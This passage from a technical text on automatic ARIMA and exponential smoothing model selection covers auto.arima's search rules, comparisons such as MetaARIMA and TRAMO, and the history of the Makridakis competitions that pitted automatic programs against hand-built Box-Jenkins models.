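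Some researchers guard against chance by adding a significance test, such as the Diebold-Mariano test, which checks whether the average difference between two sets of forecast errors could be zero. Costantini and Kunst (2018), in *On using predictive-ability tests in the selection of time-series prediction models*, note that this favours the simpler model, which is kept unless the evidence against it is strong. In simulations, adding the test often failed to improve the forecasts. Diebold, one of the test's inventors, also advises against using it to choose models. In *Comparing Predictive Accuracy Twenty Years Later*, he argues that comparisons using the full sample are simpler and more convincing.

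The evidence from inflation forecasting is mixed. Cecchetti concluded in 1995 that a model's past fit is almost no guide to how well it forecasts. Meyler and colleagues found that Irish models with a lower BIC generally forecast better, and the small model with the lowest BIC also forecast the held-out quarters best. But they had calculated BIC on data that included those quarters, so the test was not independent. For choosing the orders of an ARIMA model on a typical business series, a criterion is more practical because it uses every observation. Held-out errors are more useful for choices that cannot be made with a criterion, such as the seasonal difference in the Irish index.

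### Treating the chosen model as known

The chosen orders are uncertain whatever the method. *Estimating the ARMA orders* simulates 100 series of 100 values from an AR(2) model with coefficients 0.8 and 0.1. Using AICc, auto.arima chose an AR(1) model 71 times, the correct AR(2) 22 times and an AR(3) seven times. Most of these mistakes were harmless for point forecasts, because leaving out the second coefficient raises the error variance by about 1%, roughly as much as estimating it from 100 values does. Selection can do more harm on shorter series. In simulations of three processes with series of 24 values, Ebrahim and El-Kotory found that errors were 10 to 14% larger when the program selected the orders than when it was given them.

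The usual prediction intervals treat the chosen model as known, which makes them too narrow for two reasons.

Model selection makes the residuals misleadingly small. When selecting by AIC adds an unnecessary coefficient, that coefficient has happened to fit the noise well, lowering $-2\log L$ by about 3.6 on average. With 60 observations, including it makes the estimated error variance about 6% too small and the true one-step error variance about 6% larger. A program that tries dozens of models has many chances to include such a coefficient.

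The interval also leaves out the disagreement between models. If model $i$ has probability $w_i$ of being correct, and gives a forecast $\mu_i$ with variance $\sigma_i^2$, the full variance is

$$\sum_i w_i\sigma_i^2 + \sum_i w_i(\mu_i - \bar\mu)^2$$

where $\bar\mu$ is the weighted average forecast. The usual interval uses the variance of a single model and omits the second sum.

That sum can be large when the differencing is in doubt. The AR(1) model with a mean of 100 and a coefficient of 0.7 gave a twelve-step forecast of 100.1 from a last value of 110, with a standard deviation of 2.8. A random walk with the same errors would give 110 and a standard deviation of 6.9. With 24 observations, the Dickey-Fuller ratio for the AR(1) process would be about −2.1, so the test could easily fail to tell it from a random walk. If the two models are equally likely, the full standard deviation, including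 the uncertainty about which model is right, is 7.2.

A program that chose the AR(1) model would report a 95% interval of 94.6 to 105.6. If the series were really a random walk, that interval would contain the outcome only 25% of the time, so its average coverage over the two possibilities is 60%. Choosing the random walk would be safer, because its interval of 96.4 to 123.6 would still contain 91% of outcomes if the AR(1) model were correct. In that case, however, the interval would be more than twice as wide as necessary and centred almost 10 too high.

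## How automatic programs search for a model

A program can use tests to choose the order of differencing and an information criterion to score the models it fits, but it still needs a rule for deciding which models to fit. Hyndman and Khandakar (2008), in *Automatic Time Series Forecasting*, described one for businesses that forecast a thousand or more products every month and may have nobody trained to build ARIMA models. For monthly data with fixed differencing, their limits allow 324 combinations of $p$, $q$, $P$ and $Q$, or 648 if the constant is optional. Fitting them all to every product would take too long, so their R function auto.arima starts from a few simple models and moves step by step to better ones.

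### The steps of auto.arima

For seasonal data, the program works as follows. For non-seasonal data it skips the first step and drops the second bracket.

1. Decide whether to take a seasonal difference. The 2008 version used the Canova-Hansen test, and the current one uses the measure of seasonal strength.
2. Apply the KPSS test to the result. Take an ordinary difference each time the test rejects stationarity, up to a maximum of two.
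3. Fit four starting models: $(2,d,2)(1,D,1)$, $(0,d,0)(0,D,0)$, $(1,d,0)(1,D,0)$ and $(0,d,1)(0,D,1)$. Include a constant if steps 1 and 2 produced at most one difference in total.
4. Take the model with the lowest information criterion as the current model.
5. Try up to 17 variations on it. Eight raise or lower a single order by one, four change $p$ and $q$ together, four change $P$ and $Q$ together, and one adds or removes the constant.
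6. As soon as a variation has a lower score, make it the current model and return to step 5. Stop when no variation has a lower score.

Throughout the search, the program discards any model that it cannot estimate or that is too close to being non-stationary or non-invertible. It can always return a model, because the starting model with no autoregressive or moving-average terms cannot fail this check.

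### Limits and shortcuts

Hyndman's *R/newarima2.R* (2026), the current source code of auto.arima, allows $p$ and $q$ up to 5 and $P$ and $Q$ up to 2. The search ends after 94 models even if the models are still improving.

For short series, auto.arima also limits the seasonal orders to a third of the number of seasonal cycles in the data, and it takes no seasonal difference if the series covers two cycles or less. With 24 months of data, it therefore considers no seasonal model, even if the series clearly peaks every December. It can include seasonal coefficients once there are 36 months of data.

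The stability check looks at the roots of the autoregressive and moving-average polynomials. An AR(1) model with coefficient 0.95 has a root of 1/0.95, or 1.053, and a root of 1 would mean a random walk. The 2008 version rejected models with a root below 1.001, while the current code requires at least 1.01. This lowers the largest permitted AR(1) coefficient only from 0.999 to 0.990, but it affects seasonal coefficients much more. A seasonal coefficient $\Theta$ in a monthly model has roots of size $|\Theta|^{-1/12}$, so the largest permitted value is

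$$1.01^{-12} = 0.887$$

With weekly data and 52 seasons, it is only 0.60. A seasonal moving-average coefficient close to −1 describes a seasonal pattern that changes very slowly, which is common in practice. For example, the airline-type model with coefficients −0.70 and −0.93, which is closely related to exponential smoothing with a seasonal weight of 0.1, would fail the check.

Another shortcut is approximate estimation. If the series has more than 150 values or a seasonal period longer than 12, the program fits each candidate with a faster least-squares method and calculates an approximate score. It then refits the winner by maximum likelihood, and turns to the runner-up only if that fit fails. *Estimating the ARMA orders* shows part of such a search on 1,000 values simulated from an AR(2) model. Two of the losing candidates had approximate scores within 0.4 of each other, and the winner's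 exact score was about six points higher than its approximate one. The ranking would not change if the approximation error were the same for every model, but the program does not check whether it is.

The winner in that example was ARIMA(2,0,2). Factoring the fitted equation gives

$$(1-0.92B)(1+0.64B)\,z_t = (1+0.63B)(1-0.15B)\,\varepsilon_t$$

where $z_t$ is the distance from the mean. The two middle brackets nearly cancel, leaving an ARMA(1,1) model, and three of the four coefficients have standard errors above 1. Anderson's rule against raising $p$ and $q$ together guards against exactly this, whereas auto.arima starts with both at 2. The harm to the forecasts is small, since the redundant terms have almost no effect, but nobody should try to interpret the individual coefficients.

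For a single important series, the documentation recommends switching off both the stepwise search and the approximation. By default, however, the resulting exhaustive search considers only the 96 combinations in which $p+q+P+Q$ is at most 5, while the stepwise search has no such limit. Nixtla's *AutoARIMA Model*, a guide to the Python package StatsForecast, runs a stepwise search with the same default limits on 536 months of candy production. The search selected ARIMA$(4,0,3)(0,1,1)_{12}$, for which $p+q+P+Q$ is 8, so the default exhaustive search would not have fitted it. In R, the newer package fable sets a default limit of 6.

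### Changes between versions

The same command can select different models in different versions of the software. According to the change log on CRAN, R's package archive, auto.arima switched from AIC to AICc in version 3.17, became stricter about near-unit roots in 6.0, began using a measure of seasonal strength in 8.3 and improved its stepwise search in 8.5. Version 3.24, released in July 2012, fixed an error in 3.23 that made the program return ARIMA(0,0,0) about half the time. Anyone who needs to reproduce a forecast should record the version along with the data.

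StatsForecast reimplements the algorithm for speed. Nixtla, the company behind it, lists the same limits on the orders, the same tests and the same cap of 94 models, but approximate estimation is off by default. A more important difference is that the package did not allow a mean or a drift by default until version 2.0.0, according to the release notes on Ecosyste.ms. Without a mean, the forecasts of a stationary model approach zero. For a series that fluctuates around 100, the older default could therefore produce a long decline unrelated to the data, unless the program differenced the series or chose coefficients that made the decline very slow.

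Nixtla compared its StatsForecast program with R's auto.arima on three sets of series from the M4 forecasting competition. StatsForecast had a lower average MASE on daily data (3.26 against 4.46), hourly data (0.92 against 1.02) and weekly data (2.34 against 2.58). It also took about half the time on hourly data. These gaps in accuracy are large for two versions of the same algorithm. Most of the series were long enough for auto.arima to use its approximation, which may explain part of the difference, but the comparison does not separate the effects of the different settings.

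### Automatic ETS

A program can fit every suitable exponential smoothing model, so it needs no stepwise search. For each model, Hyndman and Khandakar's ets function estimates the smoothing weights together with the starting level, slope and seasonal terms by maximum likelihood. It then selects the model with the lowest AIC or, since version 5.0, the lowest AICc.

Hyndman and Khandakar's classification has 30 models, but by default the program leaves out those with multiplicative trends. A multiplicative trend of 5% a month more than triples the forecast in two years, so a small error in the growth rate can make the forecast badly wrong. Of the remaining 18 models, the program also leaves out the three that combine additive errors with multiplicative seasonality, because their updating equations divide the error by a seasonal factor or a level, which may be close to zero. With a level weight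 of 0.3, an error of 6 moves the level by 1.5 in a month with a seasonal factor of 1.2, but by 36 in a month with a factor of 0.05. That leaves 15 candidates for positive seasonal data, and only the six fully additive models if the data contain zeros or negative values.

AICc heavily penalizes seasonal models for short series, since every season needs its own starting value. On 24 months of data, additive seasonal smoothing without a trend has 15 parameters, including the error variance. The AICc correction alone adds 60 points, compared with 1.2 for simple exponential smoothing. Like auto.arima, the program may therefore choose a nonseasonal model despite a clear seasonal pattern, though here a strong enough pattern can overcome the penalty.

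Automatic ETS and automatic ARIMA can fit the past equally well and still disagree about the future. Hyndman and Khandakar ran both on annual US electricity generation from 1949 to 2003. The average percentage errors on the fitted data were 1.9% for ETS and 2.1% for ARIMA. These were the forecasts for 2013, in billions of kilowatt-hours:

| Program | Chosen model | Forecast | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
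| ets | ETS(M,A,N) | 4,371 | 3,012 to 5,730 |
| auto.arima | ARIMA(2,1,2) with drift | 4,529 | 4,172 to 4,887 |

The ETS interval is almost four times as wide because the ETS model lets annual growth change over time, while the ARIMA model fixes average long-run growth at 66 billion a year. Growth did slow, and the actual figure for 2013, about 4,070 billion, was outside the ARIMA interval but well inside the ETS one.

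### The airline series with and without logarithms

The hand-built model for the logged airline series is ARIMA$(0,1,1)(0,1,1)_{12}$. Automatic programs find it only if someone has taken the logarithms first:

| Program | Data | Chosen model |
|---|---|---|
| auto.arima | Logarithms, 144 months | $(0,1,1)(0,1,1)_{12}$ |
| auto.arima | Passengers, 144 months | $(2,1,1)(0,1,0)_{12}$ |
| pmdarima (a Python version) | Passengers, first 122 months | $(2,0,0)(0,1,0)_{12}$ with constant |

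On the logged series the search is easy, because the classic model is one of the four starting models. It scores almost 50 points lower than the model without coefficients, and no variation improves on it. The decision about differencing is closer. After the seasonal difference, the KPSS statistic is about 0.54 if its variance estimate allows for two lags of autocorrelation, the number auto.arima uses for a series of this length. That exceeds the threshold of 0.46, so the program takes an ordinary difference too. With four lags the statistic would be about 0.37, and the program would take only the seasonal difference.

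The two models chosen for the unlogged series are more similar than they look. The first has a moving-average coefficient of −0.98, so the factor $(1-0.98B)$ almost cancels the ordinary difference. Both models then describe the change from the same month a year earlier as an AR(2) process around a fixed mean. In the pmdarima model, from the lecture notes *Automated ARIMA Models*, the mean change is about 27 thousand passengers a year for every calendar month. But over the two years from 1958 to 1960, July's traffic grew by 131 thousand and November's by 80 thousand.

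The lecture notes also fitted the classic orders to the unlogged data and tested both models on the last 22 months. The automatic model had a MAPE of 7.7%, and the classic one 8.8%. Both forecasts were too low, by an average of 36,000 passengers for the automatic model and 41,000 for the classic one. The notes still present the classic model as the better one, partly because its AIC is 100 points lower, but AIC values are not comparable between models that difference the data differently, as these do. Neither model used logarithms, so the test does not show how much a transformation would have helped.

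The same criterion that selects the orders could have selected the scale. A likelihood for $\log y$ converts into one for $y$ by the formula

$$-2\log L_{y} = -2\log L_{\log y} + 2\sum_t \log y_t$$

The sum covers the 131 months left after differencing and adds 1,471 points to the logged model's AIC, raising it from −483 to 987. The AIC of auto.arima's model of the unlogged data is 1,018. Both models use the same two differences, so their AICs can be compared, and the logged model's is better by 31 points.

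By default, neither auto.arima nor StatsForecast makes this comparison or applies a transformation. An R user can have the package choose a power transformation, and for the airline series it selects $\lambda = -0.29$, somewhat stronger than the logarithm. Otherwise the user has to look at the plot. Hyndman and Khandakar logged the monthly number of overseas visitors to Australia before running auto.arima on it. In Minitab's *Example of Forecast with Best ARIMA Model for a seasonal model*, the analyst takes logarithms of the airline data and uses plots to choose both differences before the automatic search begins. Automatic ETS depends less on this decision because its candidates include multiplicative errors and seasonality.

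### TRAMO and X-13ARIMA-SEATS

Programs for official statistics automate more of the preparation. TRAMO, by Víctor Gómez and Agustín Maravall, prepares monthly and quarterly series for seasonal adjustment. *An Empirical Comparison between Two Automatic Procedures for Time Series*, by Njimi and Mélard, describes TRAMO's general automatic setting, which tests whether to take logarithms, fills in missing values, selects the ARIMA orders and looks for outliers. The user decides beforehand whether it should also test for calendar effects, such as the number of trading days in a month and the date of Easter.

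TRAMO looks for three kinds of outlier and represents each by an extra variable in the model. For a single unusual value, such as output in a month with a strike, the variable is 1 in that month and 0 in all others. For a permanent change in level, it is 0 before the change and 1 from then on. For a temporary change, it starts at 1 and shrinks towards 0, for example to 0.7 the next month and 0.49 the month after.

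Outliers affect the choice of orders as well as the forecasts. Suppose a series has 100 values with a standard deviation of 1 and a correlation of 0.7 between neighbours. One recording error of 10 roughly doubles the variance but hardly changes the average product of neighbouring values, so the measured correlation falls to about 0.35. A program that does not correct for the error will choose its model from distorted correlations.

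To save time, TRAMO estimates its candidates with the Hannan-Rissanen method, which first fits a long autoregression to obtain approximate errors, then estimates each ARMA model by ordinary regression on past values and past errors. Only the final model gets a full maximum-likelihood fit. Another setting skips the search and uses the airline model for every series. According to work on Eurostat's databases cited by Njimi and Mélard, this model suits many series.

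TRAMO was not designed for forecasting, but it forecasts well. Njimi and Mélard compared it with an expert system, TSE-AX, on 2,829 series from the M3 forecasting competition, in which an earlier version of TSE-AX had ranked well. They found almost no significant differences between the two. The main exception was microeconomic series, where TRAMO was slightly better.

The US Census Bureau's X-13ARIMA-SEATS bases its automatic model selection on TRAMO's and uses AICc to decide whether to take logarithms and include calendar effects. With the default settings of the R package seasonal, it takes logarithms of the airline series and selects the same orders as the hand-built model. It also flags May 1951 as about 10% too high and estimates that Easter raises traffic by almost 2%.

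The R package that contains auto.arima has had separate functions for outliers, working days and Easter since version 5.0. But auto.arima does not call them, so the user has to clean the series or supply the calendar variables. For a company with thousands of products, this can be more work than choosing the orders by hand.

### MetaARIMA

All these programs begin the search afresh with every series, however many similar ones they have already processed. Cerqueira, Inácio and Soares (2026), in *MetaARIMA*, use past results to decide which models to try. They first ran a very large experiment on 95,000 yearly, quarterly and monthly series from the M4 competition:

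1. Fit every model in a fixed set to each series and measure its MASE on held-out values. The set has 400 seasonal models, with $p$ and $q$ up to 4 and the other orders 0 or 1, or 50 models for yearly data.
2. Mark the models that came in the best quarter for that series. The single best model is too unreliable a target, because many models perform almost equally well.
3. Describe each series by 42 numbers, such as the strength of its trend and seasonality.
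4. Train a machine-learning model to predict from these numbers which ARIMA models will be in the best quarter. To simplify the task, compress the 400 yes-or-no marks into 50 numbers first.

The experiment required about 30 million model fits, but only once. For a new series, the program calculates the 42 numbers, predicts a score for every ARIMA model and draws up a shortlist of 25. The shortlist favours variety, because similar models tend to fail on the same series. After the first choice, each candidate's value is

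$$0.75 \times \text{predicted score} - 0.25 \times \text{highest correlation with a model already chosen}$$

where the correlation is between the models' errors in the M4 experiment. A candidate with a score of 0.6 and a correlation of 0.95 gets 0.21. One with a score of only 0.5 but a correlation of 0.5 gets 0.25 and goes on the list first.

The program then fits all 25 candidates to the most recent four years of a monthly series, drops the half with the worse AICc scores, doubles the length of the data and repeats until one model remains. The weak point is the use of AICc, because the shortlist can include models with different orders of differencing, and their scores are not comparable. In a four-year window, a seasonal difference removes a quarter of the data.

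The method nevertheless worked well on three other collections: the M1 and M3 competition data and a set of tourism series. These are the average MASE values, with all the other methods as implemented in StatsForecast:

| Data | MetaARIMA | AutoARIMA | AutoETS | AutoTheta |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| M1 monthly | 0.871 | 0.916 | 0.906 | 0.923 |
| M1 quarterly | 1.703 | 1.688 | 1.661 | 1.667 |
| M1 yearly | 3.820 | 3.791 | 3.957 | 3.659 |
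| M3 monthly | 0.714 | 0.737 | 0.723 | 0.724 |
| M3 quarterly | 1.140 | 1.233 | 1.144 | 1.119 |
| M3 yearly | 3.090 | 3.131 | 2.695 | 2.610 |
| Tourism monthly | 1.166 | 1.217 | 1.257 | 1.435 |
| Tourism quarterly | 1.495 | 1.618 | 1.599 | 1.648 |
| Tourism yearly | 3.477 | 3.635 | 3.630 | 3.448 |

MetaARIMA beat AutoARIMA on seven of the nine sets, by 1% to 8%, and did worse on the other two by less than 1%. It had the lowest error on every monthly set. The Theta method was better on every yearly set, with an error 16% lower on the M3 series. Cerqueira and colleagues suggest that yearly series are too short to describe reliably and that 50 models leave little room for a better choice.

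Accuracy improved as the shortlist grew to about 30 models and then declined, because a longer list gives more chances to pick a model that fits the past by luck. Judging all the candidates on the full series produced less accurate forecasts than the halving procedure.

Cerqueira and colleagues report that MetaARIMA processed 66% fewer observations than AutoARIMA on the M3 monthly data, 4.8 million against 14.1 million. The 14.1 million assumes that AutoARIMA fits 94 models to every series, the maximum it can fit. If it stopped after 32 models on average, the two totals would be about equal. The count also leaves out the M4 experiment, so the 66% is best read as an upper limit.

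On the monthly data, they also compared MetaARIMA with three pretrained neural networks that forecast a new series without fitting it:

| Data | MetaARIMA | Chronos-2 | Moirai 2 | TimesFM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| M1 monthly | 0.871 | 0.867 | 0.882 | 0.899 |
| M3 monthly | 0.714 | 0.693 | 0.694 | 0.723 |
| Tourism monthly | 1.166 | 1.166 | 1.250 | 1.359 |

Amazon's Chronos-2 was best or tied for best on all three sets, but its largest lead over MetaARIMA was 3%. MetaARIMA beat Google's TimesFM on every set and Salesforce's Moirai 2 on two. Choosing better orders within the same class of linear models therefore removed most of AutoARIMA's disadvantage against the neural networks on these data. Cerqueira and colleagues expect MetaARIMA to do worse on series unlike those in M4, such as financial data or spare parts with many months of zero demand, unless it is retrained on similar series.

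## Automatic against hand-built ARIMA models

An automatic program can fit dozens of ARIMA models in the time an analyst needs to plot one series, so the case for still building models by hand depends on which approach forecasts better. Several groups of researchers compared the two between 1979 and 1997, most using the same 111 series.

Their results bear on two claims that are easy to confuse. One is that a program forecasts as well as an expert when both use ARIMA models. The other is that ARIMA models forecast worse than simpler methods, whoever builds them. How a program compares with an expert doesn't show whether ARIMA models are a good choice for the data.

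### The dispute over the 1979 study

In the 1970s most academic forecasters considered the Box-Jenkins method the most accurate way to forecast a single series. In 1974 Newbold and Granger compared it with two automatic procedures, Holt-Winters smoothing and stepwise autoregression, and found that the Box-Jenkins forecasts were better for a "sizeable majority" of the series (quoted in Simmons, 1985, *The Development and Evaluation of a Forecasting System that Incorporates ARIMA Modeling*). Gwilym Jenkins saw little future in automation and thought that "model building is best done by the human brain" (quoted in R-bloggers, *A brief history of time series forecasting competitions*).

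Makridakis and Hibon (1979), in *Accuracy of Forecasting*, then compared more methods on 111 series. Simple exponential smoothing of the seasonally adjusted data had lower percentage errors than the Box-Jenkins models on average and at most horizons. Even a naive forecast with a seasonal adjustment was more accurate, though by a smaller margin.

This was hard to explain, because simple exponential smoothing gives the same forecasts as an ARIMA(0,1,1) model, which a Box-Jenkins analyst could have chosen wherever it suited the data. Makridakis recalled in *Commentary on the Makridakis Time Series Competition (M-Competition)* (Armstrong and Lusk, 1983) that when the two researchers presented the study to the Royal Statistical Society, critics blamed his "poor knowledge and use of the technique".

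The critics had some reason to suspect misuse, since one person had run every method in the study and nobody is an expert in all of them. But critics can raise the same objection to any disappointing result. Makridakis pointed out that they had also accused Chatfield and Prothero of misusing the Box-Jenkins method in 1973, and the Box-Jenkins analyst in a four-series competition in 1978. He had not set out to discredit the method. In a textbook he co-wrote in 1978, he still shared the common view that it was the most accurate available.

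### The 1982 competition

Makridakis answered the objection by recruiting specialists. *The Accuracy of Extrapolation (Time Series) Methods* (Makridakis, Andersen and colleagues, 1982) reports a competition with 24 methods and 1,001 new series from firms, industries, national accounts and population statistics. There were 181 yearly, 203 quarterly and 617 monthly series, and participants forecast six years, eight quarters or 18 months ahead.

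Almost all the methods ran without human intervention. Bayesian forecasting needed about five minutes of a person's time to set up, while Box-Jenkins modelling took more than an hour per series. At that rate, one analyst would have needed at least 25 working weeks to model all 1,001 series, so Allan Andersen of the University of Sydney modelled a sample of 111, taking every ninth series from the fourth onwards.

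Andersen explained in the commentary that he calculated the autocorrelations and partial autocorrelations for several orders of differencing and chose a tentative model from them. His identification software drew no plots, so he saw a graph of the series only after this step. If the series seemed to grow exponentially, or the residuals depended on the size of the observations, he started again with logarithms. He usually produced models for both the original and the logged series and chose between them by comparing their output with the historical data by eye. Most of the final models passed the residual tests, and where one failed, he had found no reasonable alternative.

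Andersen replaced any model that predicted negative values but did not otherwise adjust the forecasts. The competition therefore tested an expert's skill in choosing a model from the numbers, not what an expert could add from knowledge of a product or an industry. Newbold thought that even the statistical part was incomplete, because a sensible forecaster would first plot the data and look for outliers.

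### Automatic programs on the same series

The organisers offered the data and all the forecasts on computer tape to anyone who asked, so other researchers could run automatic ARIMA programs on the series that Andersen had modelled by hand. Simmons describes several programs of the time. Estela Dagum's program fitted three common models, kept those with random residuals and chose the one with the lowest average error. Libert's CAPRI worked through a longer list of models until it found one with significant coefficients and random residuals, and used an autoregression if none qualified. SIFT, by Hill and Woodworth, chose its model with a criterion that Akaike had published before the AIC.

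Hill and Fildes (1984), in *The accuracy of extrapolation methods; an automatic box–jenkins package sift*, ran SIFT on Andersen's 111 series and found it about as accurate as the full manual procedure. Hill and Woodworth had published the algorithm in 1980, before the competition's results appeared, so they are less likely to have designed it to suit these data.

Libert (1984), in *The M‐competition with a fully automatic box–jenkins procedure*, applied CAPRI to all 1,001 series. He recommended it for short horizons when the user does not want to take part in the modelling. For 890 of the series, the competition had no hand-built models to compare with CAPRI.

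Makridakis and Hibon returned to the question in 1997, citing both studies and a 1989 one by Texter and Ord as evidence that automatic programs did about as well as Andersen or better. They also ran a newer program by Stellwagen and Goodrich on the 111 series, and its average percentage errors were about the same as Andersen's.

Simmons's own results were less favourable to a program working alone. She extended an existing AIC-based program to handle seasonal and short series. On 21 artificial series generated from ARIMA models, its forecasts compared very well with those of the Box-Jenkins method. On Andersen's 111 real series, the best results came from averaging the program's forecasts with those of Holt-Winters smoothing. For one-step-ahead forecasts, the combination's median percentage error was 2.6% lower than Andersen's. Andersen's median error was 5.3%, so if the difference is relative,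 it is about 0.1 percentage points. Simmons recommended using the program alone only for data known to come from an ARIMA process, which a business forecaster can rarely know.

The programs did not need to find the same models as Andersen to achieve similar accuracy. In later work, Andersen found that his choice among adequate models made no difference to the competition's error measures. Lusk and Neves (1984), in *A comparative ARIMA analysis of the 111 series of the Makridakis competition*, also developed their own ARIMA models for the 111 series and compared them with his, so the evidence on hand-built models does not come entirely from one analyst.

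However, these studies confirm one another less strongly than their number suggests, because most of them compared a program with the same 111 sets of forecasts by Andersen. If he was unlucky in the periods he had to forecast, every program compared with him looked better. Unlike Andersen, the later researchers could also obtain the outcomes before they ran their programs.

### Experts and novices

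*Comparing for Different Time Series Methods the Value of Technical Expertise* (Carbone, Andersen and colleagues, 1983) tested several forecasters, so its results do not depend on one analyst. The experiment used 25 series and three methods: Box-Jenkins, Holt-Winters and an adaptive filter by Carbone and Longini. Experts and people with limited training produced forecasts with each method, and the researchers compared these with those from automatic procedures.

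They found that technical expertise, individual analysis of each series and judgemental adjustment were "of little value" for accuracy. People with limited training also did significantly better with the simpler methods than with Box-Jenkins. Armstrong (1984), in *Forecasting by Extrapolation*, inferred from this experiment and from Hill and Fildes that users with modest skill had little need for experts.

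That conclusion is stronger than 25 series can support. Suppose an expert's forecasts are better than a program's on 60% of all series. This would be a substantial advantage, since a simple average of six methods, which was among the most successful entries in the 1982 competition, beat the individual methods on 59% of series on average, according to Winkler. With 25 series, the expert would need at least 18 wins for a significant result in a two-sided sign test at the 5% level. That would happen only about 15% of the time, so the experiment would usually show no significant difference. With 111 series, the expert would need 67 wins and would get them about half the time.

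The experiment and the replications therefore make it unlikely that experts had a large advantage in choosing ARIMA models from the data alone, though a small one is possible. They also provide little evidence about how often a program makes a serious mistake that an expert would notice, because a few very bad forecasts can go unnoticed in an average over many series.

### ARIMA against simpler methods

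Even if a program matches the expert, both may be using the wrong class of models. Gardner, who commented on the 1982 competition, saw "no important advantage" for Box-Jenkins anywhere in its results. On yearly data, Andersen's models did about as well as simple exponential smoothing, which did badly because it ignores trends. On monthly data, simple smoothing with a seasonal adjustment did better than Andersen's models. Makridakis and Hibon's later summary shows the same pattern as the 1979 study, with simple smoothing more accurate than Box-Jenkins overall and at most horizons.

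David Pack, a Box-Jenkins forecaster at Union Carbide, objected that the competition used only one starting point to forecast each series. He had forecast the airline series with the same model from each of seven consecutive months. The mean squared error over the following year was 2.4 times as large for the worst starting month as for the best.

Carbone and Andersen tested how much this mattered for the competition. They moved the starting point through the whole test period and made 1,528 one-step forecasts, without re-estimating the models. For comparison they used AEP, an automatic method that does not belong to the Box-Jenkins family. These are the mean absolute percentage errors:

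| Method and starting points | Yearly | Quarterly | Monthly | All series |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Box-Jenkins, one start | 7.2 | 7.6 | 12.1 | 10.3 |
| AEP, one start | 7.1 | 8.3 | 11.2 | 9.8 |
| Box-Jenkins, all starts | 7.9 | 9.7 | 10.0 | 9.8 |
| AEP, all starts | 7.2 | 10.1 | 10.6 | 10.2 |

Carbone concluded that the two designs gave similar results. The errors are close, but the ranking of the methods changed. AEP was ahead by 0.5 percentage points with one starting point, and Box-Jenkins was ahead by 0.4 with all of them. The monthly series account for the reversal. The medians also reversed, with AEP going from 4.6% to 5.4% and Box-Jenkins from 5.3% to 5.2%. Differences of this size between one-step errors are therefore weak evidence for either method. Makridakis replied that he had repeated Holt's method, optimising the parameters separately for each horizon, and found little change,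 but this does not address how two methods rank against each other.

The ranking also depends on the error measure. Andersen preferred the geometric mean of the squared one-step errors, which gives equal weight to equal proportional improvements. Suppose one method has squared errors of 1 and 16 on two series, and another has 3 and 12. The second method has the lower arithmetic mean (7.5 against 8.5), but the first has the lower geometric mean (4 against 6). By the geometric mean, Andersen found Box-Jenkins a little better than the simpler methods for short-term forecasts of the quarterly and monthly series. For longer horizons, the choice of method hardly mattered.

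Newbold had a different explanation for cases in which smoothing clearly beat an ARIMA model. When he and Granger examined such cases in their own study, they often found that an outlier had led them to the wrong model. An expert who plots the series first can avoid some of these mistakes, and so can a program that tests for outliers, such as TRAMO. Newbold doubted that further competitions would teach forecasters much and wanted detailed case studies of single problems. Makridakis answered that critics had dismissed the earlier case studies too, by blaming the analyst.

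The choice of series may also have hidden the strengths of ARIMA models. Pack's *Why didn't Box-Jenkins win (again)* (1983), a conference paper from Oak Ridge National Laboratory, found that many of the 111 series were very short, had obvious structural changes or contained little information about their future. Pack compared the methods to a Ford and a Jeep, which perform alike on flat ground and differ only on rough terrain. On a random walk, for example, even the most elaborate model cannot beat the naive forecast.

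Another commentator, Robert McLaughlin, supports this with a comparison of 15 methods on the monthly series. Only six beat the naive forecast once he had removed seasonality. The methods' advantage over a plain naive forecast came mostly from predicting the seasonal pattern.

Such series also make it harder to see differences between experts and programs. If an expert's models reduced the error by 10% on a quarter of the series and made no difference on the rest, the average reduction would be only about 2.5%, assuming similar errors on all series. Pack saw no need to apologise for spending an hour on a few very important series, where a bad forecast could cost far more than the analyst's time. But a company rarely knows in advance which of its series will benefit from the extra work. The Oak Ridge paper concedes that, if the 111 series are typical of those found in practice, forecasts from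 past values alone will often fail whatever the method.

Armstrong counted 39 published comparisons of simple and sophisticated methods. In 21 of them the difference was negligible, while 11 favoured the more sophisticated method and seven the simpler one. He then set aside three of the 11 because later work had challenged them, and three more because the "sophisticated" method was exponential smoothing, which left five favouring sophistication and seven favouring simplicity. The count shows that extra complexity had brought no reliable gain. It does not show that ARIMA models generally did worse, because Armstrong judged the sophistication of each method himself and many of the studies did not involve ARIMA. The argument continued for years, and Pack (1990) published *In defense of ARIMA modeling* in reply to the critics.

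### Differencing as the weak step

In their 1997 paper, Makridakis and Hibon tried to find out which part of the Box-Jenkins method caused its poor results. Stellwagen and Goodrich's program had done about as well as Andersen on the 111 series, so Makridakis and Hibon used it in his place on all 1,001 series and changed one step of the method at a time.

Removing the seasonal pattern before fitting the model reduced the errors slightly at nearly every horizon, but the differences were not statistically significant. Taking logarithms or applying another power transformation also helped slightly, more so at longer horizons, but the difference was significant only for forecasts 18 months ahead.

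The treatment of trends mattered more. Makridakis and Hibon tried four ways of flattening the trend in the forecasts, including Gardner and McKenzie's damped trend and the level forecast of simple exponential smoothing. All four were consistently more accurate than ordinary differencing, and nearly always more accurate than a fitted straight line. With the trend flattened, ARMA models were slightly more accurate than the smoothing methods that had beaten them before. Makridakis and Hibon concluded that the main problem with ARIMA models was differencing, the "I" in the name.

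Parzen's entry in the 1982 competition gives some support to this diagnosis. His automatic ARARMA method also fits an ARMA model, but instead of differencing, it first removes the trend with an autoregression that need not be stationary. Makridakis placed it among the three best methods on the 111 series, together with Lewandowski's, which also flattened its trends, and Holt's. The hand-built Box-Jenkins models were not among the three, so the automatic method did better, probably because it treated the trend differently.

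Gardner and McKenzie had already shown in 1985 that damping worked well on these 1,001 series, so its success in 1997 was not an independent test. Differencing also does not rule out a damped trend, since the damped-trend method is equivalent to an ARIMA(1,1,2) model. The results therefore suggest that the problem was more in how analysts and programs chose and estimated their models than in the limits of the ARIMA equations.

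Makridakis and Hibon also tested whether choosing $p$ and $q$ was worth the effort. They seasonally adjusted each series and applied one fixed model to all of them. Always using an AR(1), an AR(2) or an ARMA(1,1) model gave forecasts at least as accurate as letting the program choose. Pure moving-average models were worse at short horizons and better at long ones. On these data, neither studying the autocorrelations nor requiring random residuals improved the forecasts, although Andersen had spent much of his time on these steps. This may help explain why programs with very different rules for choosing the orders came close to his accuracy.

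## Automatic methods in the large forecasting competitions

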